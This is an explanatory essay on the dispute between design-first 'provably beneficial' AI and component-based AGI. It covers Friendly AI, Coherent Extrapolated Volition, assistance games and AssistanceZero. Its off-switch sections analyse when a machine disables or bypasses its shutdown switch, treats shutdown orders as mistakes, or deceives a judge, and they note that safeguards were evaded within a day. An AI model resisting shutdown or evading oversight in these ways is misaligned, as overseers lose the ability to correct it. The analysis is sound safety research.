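# Provably Beneficial AI and the Component-Based Route to General Intelligence

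## The two approaches and the dispute between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers who expect someone to build it have disagreed for a quarter of a century about how to make it act for human benefit. Some think its builders should use formal design and proof to ensure that it is benevolent before switching it on. Others think that no such proof is available, and that builders should work out which parts a general intelligence needs, build them, and study early versions to learn how to make the whole system behave well.

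From 2001 to 2012, the argument was mainly between Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, who wanted the design settled first, and Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, two researchers who were building AGI systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later gave the design-first view a new mathematical form.

### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about the arms races that new technology might set off. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that can replace a person at almost any point in industrial or military operations. He added that they did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

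Hardly anyone in AI seems to have noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Shane Legg, say in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, dates this to "2002 or so". He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives and Legg suggested the phrase. Goertzel had considered "strong AI" but disliked it, partly because it makes every existing system "weak" and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about "general", since no real system will ever be totally general.

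The book's definition differs from Gubrud's. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. A program that could replace people in nearly every office and factory, but did not understand how it works, would count as AGI under Gubrud's definition but perhaps not under Goertzel's. Burnell and colleagues use a third standard, the full range of human cognitive capabilities.

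### Friendly AI and provably beneficial AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied his term "Friendly AI" to systems that can already make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and defined it as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. Because the definition covers systems far beyond the human level, a solution may not depend on the AI being dim or believing something false, since it would fail in the long run. For the same reason, designers should assume that they cannot hold the AI in check by force. Yudkowsky roughly summarized friendly action as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that he meant this summary for human readers, not for an AI.

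That definition does not mention proof. By October 2010, however, Goertzel took the institute to be demanding a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", and he complained, in an essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) website, that its supporters rarely clarified the word "provably". He suggested it could mean that mathematical arguments imply the system is safe, given assumptions that some responsible party believes reasonable. A guarantee can hardly offer more than this, because its conclusion follows from stated assumptions, with certainty or with a proved bound on its probability, and is no stronger than those assumptions.

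"Provably beneficial AI" is Russell's term and the title of a 2017 talk. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers build a system to optimise "a fixed, known objective" (*If We Succeed*, 2022). Outside the laboratory, people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did state. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell instead proposes a machine whose only aim is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. He and his colleagues model this as an assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff that only the human knows, and they prove results about it under stated assumptions.

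Neither Yudkowsky nor Russell asks programmers to write a complete list of human values. Yudkowsky says a Friendly AI should not need instructions for every situation, and an ideal one would do the right thing even where a programmer was mistaken about what that was. Russell gets a similar result by making the machine uncertain about human preferences. Because it does not treat its current guess as final, it has a reason to keep observing people and deferring to them. But "Friendly" describes a result without specifying how to achieve it, whereas Russell commits himself to a particular kind of design. As the standard for good behaviour, Yudkowsky came to favour what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called extrapolated volition, while Russell starts from the preferences people reveal by what they do. Russell applies his criticism not only to superhuman machines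 but also to the algorithms that choose content on social media, which he says learn to make people more predictable because predictable people are easier to get clicks from.

### Components as abilities and as mechanisms

The component-based route is to work out what general intelligence consists of, then build or measure those components. "Component" has two meanings here, and an author may intend only one.

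A component can be a cognitive ability, meaning something a system can do, such as remembering or planning, regardless of how it does it. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten such faculties and propose to test AI systems on each, comparing them with human adults. The year before, a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety had published another list of ten, which according to Fortune (2026) drew on a long-standing psychological model of human intelligence.

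A component can also be a mechanism that somebody designs and connects to other mechanisms. A cognitive architecture is a plan of these mechanisms and how they exchange information. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel explains that his architecture, OpenCog, uses a method for combining logic with probability alongside several other methods, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

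Memory shows how different testing for an ability can be from building it. Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time. A database has this ability to some degree, and so does a program that keeps notes in a text file. A tester doesn't need to know which of these a system uses, but someone building a mind has to choose a mechanism and make it work with the other parts. From a complete list of abilities, the builder could learn what was still missing but very little about how to make it.

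It also would not show whether the finished system would behave well. That depends on the system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Burnell and colleagues give appetite for risk and alignment with human values as examples. They call propensities critical to study but leave a full account of them outside their framework.

### Testing, verification and validation

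Much of the dispute is about what kind of evidence can show that a machine is safe. To illustrate the kinds of evidence, suppose an engineer has written the program that controls a lift's doors and motor.

She can test the lift by running it through ten thousand trips. If the cabin never moves with its doors open, she has good evidence that it won't on similar trips. But none of those trips included a power failure in the half-second before the doors meet, so a fault that appears only then may still be there.

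In formal verification, she instead writes a specification, which is a precise statement of the property she wants, in this case that the cabin never moves while the doors are open. She describes the lift by three facts: whether the doors are open or closed, whether the cabin is moving or still, and whether it is level with a floor or between floors. Of the eight possible states, the specification forbids the two in which the cabin is moving with its doors open. For each of the other six, she goes through everything that could happen next and shows that no step leads into a forbidden state. A lift that starts in a permitted state will then stay in permitted states however long it runs and whichever buttons people press. The proof covers every case in the model, including the power failure if she put power failures into the model.

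The proof does not cover anything she left out. The program detects the doors only through a sensor. If the sensor jams at "closed", the cabin can move with its doors open even though every step of the proof is correct. Her description of the doors, cabin and sensor is a small world model, a formal account of the environment from which she derives the effects of the program's actions. The proof holds for the real lift only as far as that account is accurate.

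Validation is the remaining step of checking whether she specified the right thing. One of the six permitted states has the cabin stopped between two floors with its doors open, so the program could leave a passenger facing an open shaft without violating the specification. A lift that never moves also satisfies it. A proof that the program meets the specification can't reveal either problem, because in both cases the program does meet it. Someone has to notice that the specification is too weak, either by thinking about how people use lifts or by watching them use one.

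Validation is far harder for an AGI than for the lift, and both sides knew this early. Goertzel pointed out in his IEET essay that one might prove that a certain design will achieve a goal G and still be unable to use the result, because nobody knows how to reduce "safety" or "Friendliness" to a precise G. Yudkowsky had raised much the same worry in 2001, when he wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would remove any anxiety that Friendliness had been "defined incorrectly". So a proof does not settle which specification to choose. Goertzel's preferred method, building early systems and observing them, is a form of testing, and testing can miss problems in cases that have not yet come up.

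### The Singularity Institute and OpenCog

The two sides began on good terms. The non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Creating Friendly AI* with praise from Goertzel at the front: "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

In 2008 the institute helped to pay for Goertzel's work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI that grew out of software from his company Novamente. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, in January the institute began funding a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Novamente was a major contributor of staff and other resources, and Google supported eleven students that summer. Researchers in the wider field also met in Memphis that March for AGI-08, the first conference on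 AGI, whose declared aim was to create "intelligence as a whole" by exploring every available path.

Goertzel also took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though he says he directed no research there apart from OpenCog. The arrangement gradually ended after Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus, and Goertzel, after some delay, gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. This is only Goertzel's side of the story, told cordially while he and Vassar were serving together on the board of another organisation.

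The disagreement intensified in October 2010. After Goertzel posted about his current AGI project, readers sympathetic to the institute filled the comments with hopes that it would fail, because they believed AGI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everyone. He answered with the IEET essay, in which he called their belief the "Scary Idea". That belief included the expectation of a hard takeoff, in which AI would improve itself very quickly from roughly human-level to far superhuman. He proposed instead to build modest systems first (artificial toddlers, robot maids, helpers for scientists), study their ethics as well as their cognition, work towards a theory based on the findings, and let humanity use that theory to decide the next step. He accepted that the decision might be to pause. He also said that the institute's own research group was doing no practical AGI work at the time.

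Sixteen months later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) started from the view that a method of guaranteeing friendliness seemed unlikely, and looked for ways to improve the odds. Pitt was the developer whose work on OpenCog the institute had once funded.

By then Luke Muehlhauser was running the institute and had opened a public correspondence with the AGI builders. He began his exchange with Goertzel, in January 2012, by listing what they agreed on. They agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it was a potential threat to humanity's existence, and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. They then spent much of the exchange on how one ought to reason. Muehlhauser wanted an AI to approximate the ideal given by probability theory and decision theory. Goertzel replied that the mathematics behind that ideal assumes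 conditions that no mind with limited computing power can meet. The same question applies to any proof of safety, because the proof is about an idealised machine and somebody then has to apply it to a real one.

The correspondence resumed in April, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser had a similar exchange with Wang, who designed a reasoning system called NARS. Wang expected an AGI's goals to change with its experience, so he put more weight on its education than on its initial design. That December, the University of Oxford hosted a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI jointly with the AGI researchers' annual meeting, according to the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*.

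### The arrival of trained neural networks

During this dispute, the field moved to a different approach, artificial neural networks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI a Very Short History* (2024), they became the mainstream approach to AI in 2012, once researchers combined them with graphics processors and large amounts of data. Legg, by then a co-founder of DeepMind, continued to pursue AGI with the new approach. Today's leading systems are large neural networks. Their developers set up a training process that adjusts an enormous number of internal values until the outputs improve, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. These systems were developed without a proof of benevolence or a plan of cognitive parts like OpenCog.

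Supporters of each programme therefore have to explain how it applies to machines that neither programme produced. The lift engineer could read her program and list its states. A trained network contains no readable description of what it will do, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to specify what they would verify. According to ITU's *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, Russell told a summit in 2020 that the AI frameworks and models of the day did not yet make it possible to build reliably good AI.

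For the component-based route, the answer depends on whether "component" means an ability or a mechanism. Abilities carry over easily because Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and prescribe no design. Mechanisms are harder to apply because engineers did not design separate parts for memory or reasoning inside the network. However, developers now surround a network with instructions, software tools and sometimes calls to other AI systems, which are engineered parts. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, partly because these parts may be hard to separate.

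## Defining the benevolence that is to be guaranteed

A proof of benevolence needs a specification, and nobody has written one as simple as the rule about the lift's doors for an AGI. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI should derive its goal from people's extrapolated volition, but the proposal remained a sketch. From 2016, Russell and his colleagues developed a mathematical model, with theorems, in which the machine does not know the goal.

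### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004) argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that choosing the goal was one of three problems, and not the hardest. Builders also had to keep the goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself, and to find a kind of goal whose pursuit would not wipe out humanity in some unforeseen way. His example was an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

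Yudkowsky begins his account of the goal with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. This case is easy because a Fred who knew that would differ little from the actual one. Fred's volition is much harder to determine if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. He would need years of education, and different courses of education might turn him into people who would write different AIs.

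An AI that extrapolates volition therefore needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the dynamic. Programmers would write the initial version, and a generally intelligent AI would run it on what it knew about people's minds. The procedure would work out what each person would want if they had the knowledge they lack, as with the diamond, and more time and ability to think. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would get the simpler method he would have preferred after another week's thought.

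The procedure also considers how people wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real reason is hatred, and he believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The procedure models people growing up together. Finally, it applies to itself. It counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace itself if they would want that.

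Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of a person's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable those wishes are. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

The AI would then act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, though a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes turn out too chaotic to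 extrapolate, a young AI should leave the problem to a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

This is still a long way from a specification. Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc and described the central step only as "something complicated". He also pointed out that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" does not mean it extrapolates anyone's volition. Someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the movement of its leaves as his wishes. A proof that an AI runs this program correctly would not guarantee Fred any benefit.

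### Hibbard's critique and Goertzel's alternatives

Bill Hibbard, who had already criticised the Singularity Institute's earlier guidelines on Friendly AI, doubted in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the extrapolation would converge. A prediction of what humanity would come to want is a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by having the AI stop when the spread is too great. But Hibbard noted that stopping the AI does nothing to prevent another group from building a superintelligence by other means.

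Hibbard also asked what would guide the system before it had worked out anybody's volition. It would have to learn a great deal before it could do the extrapolation, and he thought efficient learning depends on reinforcement, which requires some values from the start. According to Hibbard, the institute answered that the early system would be a non-sentient optimisation process, not a mind. The difficulty remains, because an optimisation process also needs an objective.

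His own proposal was for the AI to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into one value that weights the future heavily, and keep interacting with people instead of computing a final answer once. He thought the smiling-face example was unfair to this idea, since a superintelligence would surely be able to tell a person from a drawing. It probably would, but the example concerns the goal that training leaves in the system, and a system can tell people from drawings and still pursue a goal that either would satisfy.

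To avoid some of the subtleties of extrapolation, Goertzel proposed Coherent Aggregated Volition in 2010, which looks for a reasonably compact and consistent set of values close to those that humanity collectively holds. Goertzel and Pitt explain how this differs from Yudkowsky's method with the example of Bob Jones, who often feels a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method leaves "killing Martians" out of Bob's contribution because of that aspiration. Goertzel's leaves it out because the desire is presumably uncommon and doesn't belong in the most compact and coherent account of human values.

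The two methods could give different answers if hatred of Martians were common. Extrapolation could still remove the hatred if the people who felt it wished they did not, whereas aggregation might well keep it. But aggregation starts from values that people already have and can confirm. People would find it much harder to check a prediction of what they would want after becoming wiser.

Goertzel and Pitt came to prefer the name Coherent Blended Volition because readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged". A blend should combine the most essential elements of divergent views into a harmonious whole, and the people who hold those views must agree to some extent that the blend includes enough of their own. This makes the goal partly a matter of negotiation. A mathematician might be able to define "compact" and "consistent", but what counts as "enough" depends on what those people will accept.

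### Russell's principles and the assistance game

Russell condenses his approach into three principles: the machine aims only to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. An obvious way to apply these is inverse reinforcement learning. The machine watches what a person does, assumes that she does it well, and works out which reward would make that behaviour the best choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in this method. The first, which is easy to correct, is that a robot that adopted a person's reward as its own would seek coffee for itself instead of getting it for her. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. She would do better to explain the steps,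 show it where the spare supplies are and let it try, even if the first results are undrinkable.

They therefore modelled the problem as an assistance game. Its formal elements are:

- a set S of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
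- a set Θ of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the human's own;
- a reward function R, which assigns a payoff to each combination of state, actions and θ, the same for both players;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later payoffs count for less.

At the start, both the human and the robot know P₀, but only the human observes θ. At each step, they see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same payoff, so both gain when the human teaches the robot θ.

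Sometimes the human should teach the robot by doing something that would be a mistake if she were alone. In one of the paper's examples, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any combination, and the robot can then make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and assumes that she acts as she would alone. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot saw two paperclips, it would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make ninety paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes fifty of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own items but gains her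 3.2 on the robot's.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that one can find the best pair of strategies by solving a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot observe everything relevant. The robot has to remember only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history of the game. This makes the computation exponentially easier than it is for cooperative games with hidden information in general, though it can still be very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed another exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The human and robot could achieve the best pair of strategies if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, but a real robot has to work with people who haven't agreed to any such plan.

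### Why an uncertain machine would leave its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve the objective while off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the objective changes this. In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to the human, u, may be positive or negative. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

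Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of the possible values of u weighted by their probabilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the plan when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average is never less than E[u] or 0. So the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

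Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The robot does better to wait, even though it thinks the plan is probably good. Waiting has an expected value 4 higher than acting, which is the loss of 20 that the human would prevent multiplied by its probability of 0.2. This advantage depends on the human's choice being connected with u. A robot that expected the switch to operate at random would gain nothing by waiting.

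"Provably" therefore applies to a conditional statement about one decision. Suppose the robot's payoff is the human's payoff, she knows u and chooses accordingly, and waiting doesn't reduce that payoff. Then a robot that maximises its expected payoff does at least as well, by its own probabilities, by leaving her in control of the switch as by any other choice. If those probabilities are correct, the same is true of her average payoff. The theorem does not establish that any actual robot has this payoff, that its program computes these averages correctly, or that her preferences are good for anybody else.

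### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human in the example sometimes chooses wrongly, with probability p, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth 8(1 − p) − 4p, or 8 − 12p. This equals 4, the value of acting at once, when p is 1/3. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by acting without waiting for her decision.

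At that point, her pressing the switch no longer changes the robot's decision. If p is 0.1, her press lowers the plan's expected value to about −11 by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence). If p is 0.4, the expected value after her press is still about +2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of error, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's probabilities for u form a bell curve and derived a formula for its incentive to wait. The incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision depends on u, and shrinks with the loss the robot would expect if the switch operated at random. They give an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as an example of a machine that should not defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends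 the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer who added more uncertainty for safety would give the robot more reason to wait but make it less useful to the human. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

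### Errors in the machine's own model

The possibilities the robot considers must also include the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown order. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ and value the risky option at 2 or 54.

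The faulty machine takes the risky option whatever θ is and whatever the human advises. A shutdown button makes no difference, because the machine treats any shutdown order as a mistake. Its model allows for an occasional random instruction from the human, and the plan is good under every value of θ it considers. In 5% of cases the error causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5, while all the other cases together contribute at most 1.45.

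The off-switch theorem still holds here, but it no longer protects anyone. In the earlier example, let q be the probability the robot assigns to the plan being bad. Waiting is better than acting only if the human's error rate p is below 2q/(1 + q). When q is 0.2, the limit is one third. Carey's faulty machine in effect has q = 0, so the limit is zero and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

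Carey then tried some repairs. Programming the machine to obey every shutdown order restored a positive result, but when he gave the faulty machine a way to avoid the state in which the button works, it did so. A large reward for shutting down made correctly programmed machines shut down as well. He also tried giving the machine a reward for shutting down exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing. This worked when avoiding the button left the machine slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it left the machine slightly better off. He concluded that it is important to look for machines that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, so that safety does not depend on a flawless model of human preferences.

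MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, raised a related objection that does not depend on a bug, called the problem of fully updated deference. If a machine defers to people because they know something about its proper target that it doesn't, it can do even better by observing them to learn the target. Once it has learned what it can, it has no further reason to defer. For example, if observation lowers q from 0.2 to 0.02, the limit on p, the error rate that the machine will tolerate, falls from about 33% to about 4%. The machine will then bypass a person who is wrong 5% of the time.

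If the machine has learned correctly, this may be what the person would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot with no uncertainty about the person's preferences may still have a reason to defer, because the person may know something about the world that it doesn't. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine has learned the wrong thing, and Carey's example shows that it can be just as confident in those cases. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to consult people about the colour because it is uncertain about it, but it has no doubts about the paperclips.

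Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit to their own model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about u. If there were other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

### What behaviour cannot reveal about preferences

Russell's third principle makes behaviour the source of information about preferences, but even perfectly rational behaviour may leave a machine in doubt. Suppose a kitchen robot is trying to find out whether its owner is a vegetarian. A vegetarian would choose beans over chicken, while someone who likes both equally would be equally likely to choose either. If the robot starts with even odds and sees her choose the beans, the probability that she is a vegetarian rises only to two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) generalises this result. If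 every action that is best for a person's real goal is also best for some other goal, seeing her take one of those actions leaves the machine uncertain of her goal, however rational she is. The paper studies an alternative in which the human chooses actions partly to teach and the assistant interprets them as teaching, and works out when this recovers an optimal solution to the full assistance game.

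Teaching helps if the human is rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered what a machine can infer if it does not know how rational she is. They modelled a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. The machine sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

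Suppose someone spends the evening before an exam playing cards. She may care more about cards than the exam and be acting sensibly, or she may care more about the exam and lack self-control. Her behaviour is even consistent with wanting to fail and being so bad at getting what she wants that she usually passes. Watching her for longer doesn't reveal which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a machine that could predict what she would do in any situation could not tell from her behaviour alone. They also show that an AI acting on a reward inferred this way cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the greatest possible.

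Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each combination of planner and reward. Some of the simplest combinations were empty, such as a person who values doing exactly what she does, or one who wants nothing but behaves the same way. They also found that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and hardly lengthens the program. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

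The claim that any sensible account of a person is much more complicated than these is a conjecture, and the evidence cited for it is mostly qualitative. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to state how large this effect is for that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

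The off-switch game gives a small example of the same ambiguity. When the human presses the switch, the plan was worth −20 if she is always right and +10 if she is always wrong. The robot needs p to tell which, and somebody has to supply p. Armstrong and Mindermann call such inputs normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set would be enough for a machine to infer the rest. Russell's third principle can still hold, but only if the designer adds assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour, and observation alone cannot confirm those assumptions.

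### When the machine knows something the human does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows exactly what the plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also coauthored, drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The deletion code works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and she and the assistant cannot communicate.

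| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human's best policy is to refuse when she has version 1.0, where the average payoff of running the code is −1, and agree when she has version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because running the older code gains 3 or loses only 1, while the newer code can crash her computer. So under the best joint strategy, the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational human half of the time.

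In the model, she is better off for it, but she has lost the assurance that she can always stop the machine, which was the attraction of the original result. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, some natural remedies, such as giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing the two a limited amount of communication, can lead the assistant to defer less often. If either can pass on everything they have observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. That will be hard to arrange when the machine has more sensors and thinks faster than a person, which is when people would most want a reliable off switch.

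### Assistance games in Minecraft

Researchers had solved assistance games only in very small settings, typically with ten or so possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), with Russell again a co-author, introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It is set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A human player has a particular house in mind, and the assistant must help build it without seeing the design. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. The two players share one score, which goes up by 1 for each correct placement or removal and down by 1 for each incorrect one.

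A standard trial-and-error learning algorithm did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own actions, which helped slightly. They warned that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

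The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of moves before choosing one, as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. In tests with a simulated human and unfamiliar houses, it built 27% of the house, compared with about 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm, and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

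To develop the simulated human used to train assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with what they did, which also tested the assumption that people act rationally. Models designed only to achieve the goal as well as possible predicted the players' actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing about 97% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with those models were also the least helpful. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

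Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their approach with one modelled on the training of chatbots, in which an assistant first learns to predict human actions and then imitates an expert helper. Working with the best simulated human, the imitation-trained assistant built about 3% of the house and the AssistanceZero assistant 26%. Sixteen people also each built a house alone, with each assistant, and with an experienced human player, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human helper 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero would remove others like them.

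This is good evidence that assistance games can work well beyond toy problems. It is weaker evidence about benevolence, because each participant had one fixed goal and could see a blueprint of it in the game. Nobody has such a blueprint of their preferences about the world. The study also did not include a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. No theorem covers the trained assistant, whose network approximates the best response to a model of a human player, so the evidence that it behaves well comes from tests.

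Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to train a language model in this way. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, a second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. They expect this to reduce the assistant's incentive to deceive, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. The assistant would still have that incentive if it could fool the judge too.

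## What formal verification can establish about an AI system

The evidence that the Minecraft assistant behaves well comes from tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen others including Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. It points out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. A driverless car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once in a million miles if conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

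The paper uses bridge-building as its model of progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but engineers achieved that improvement without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

### World model, specification and verifier

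A "guaranteed safe" system, in the paper's sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the lift example, the engineer wrote the first two and did the verification by hand.

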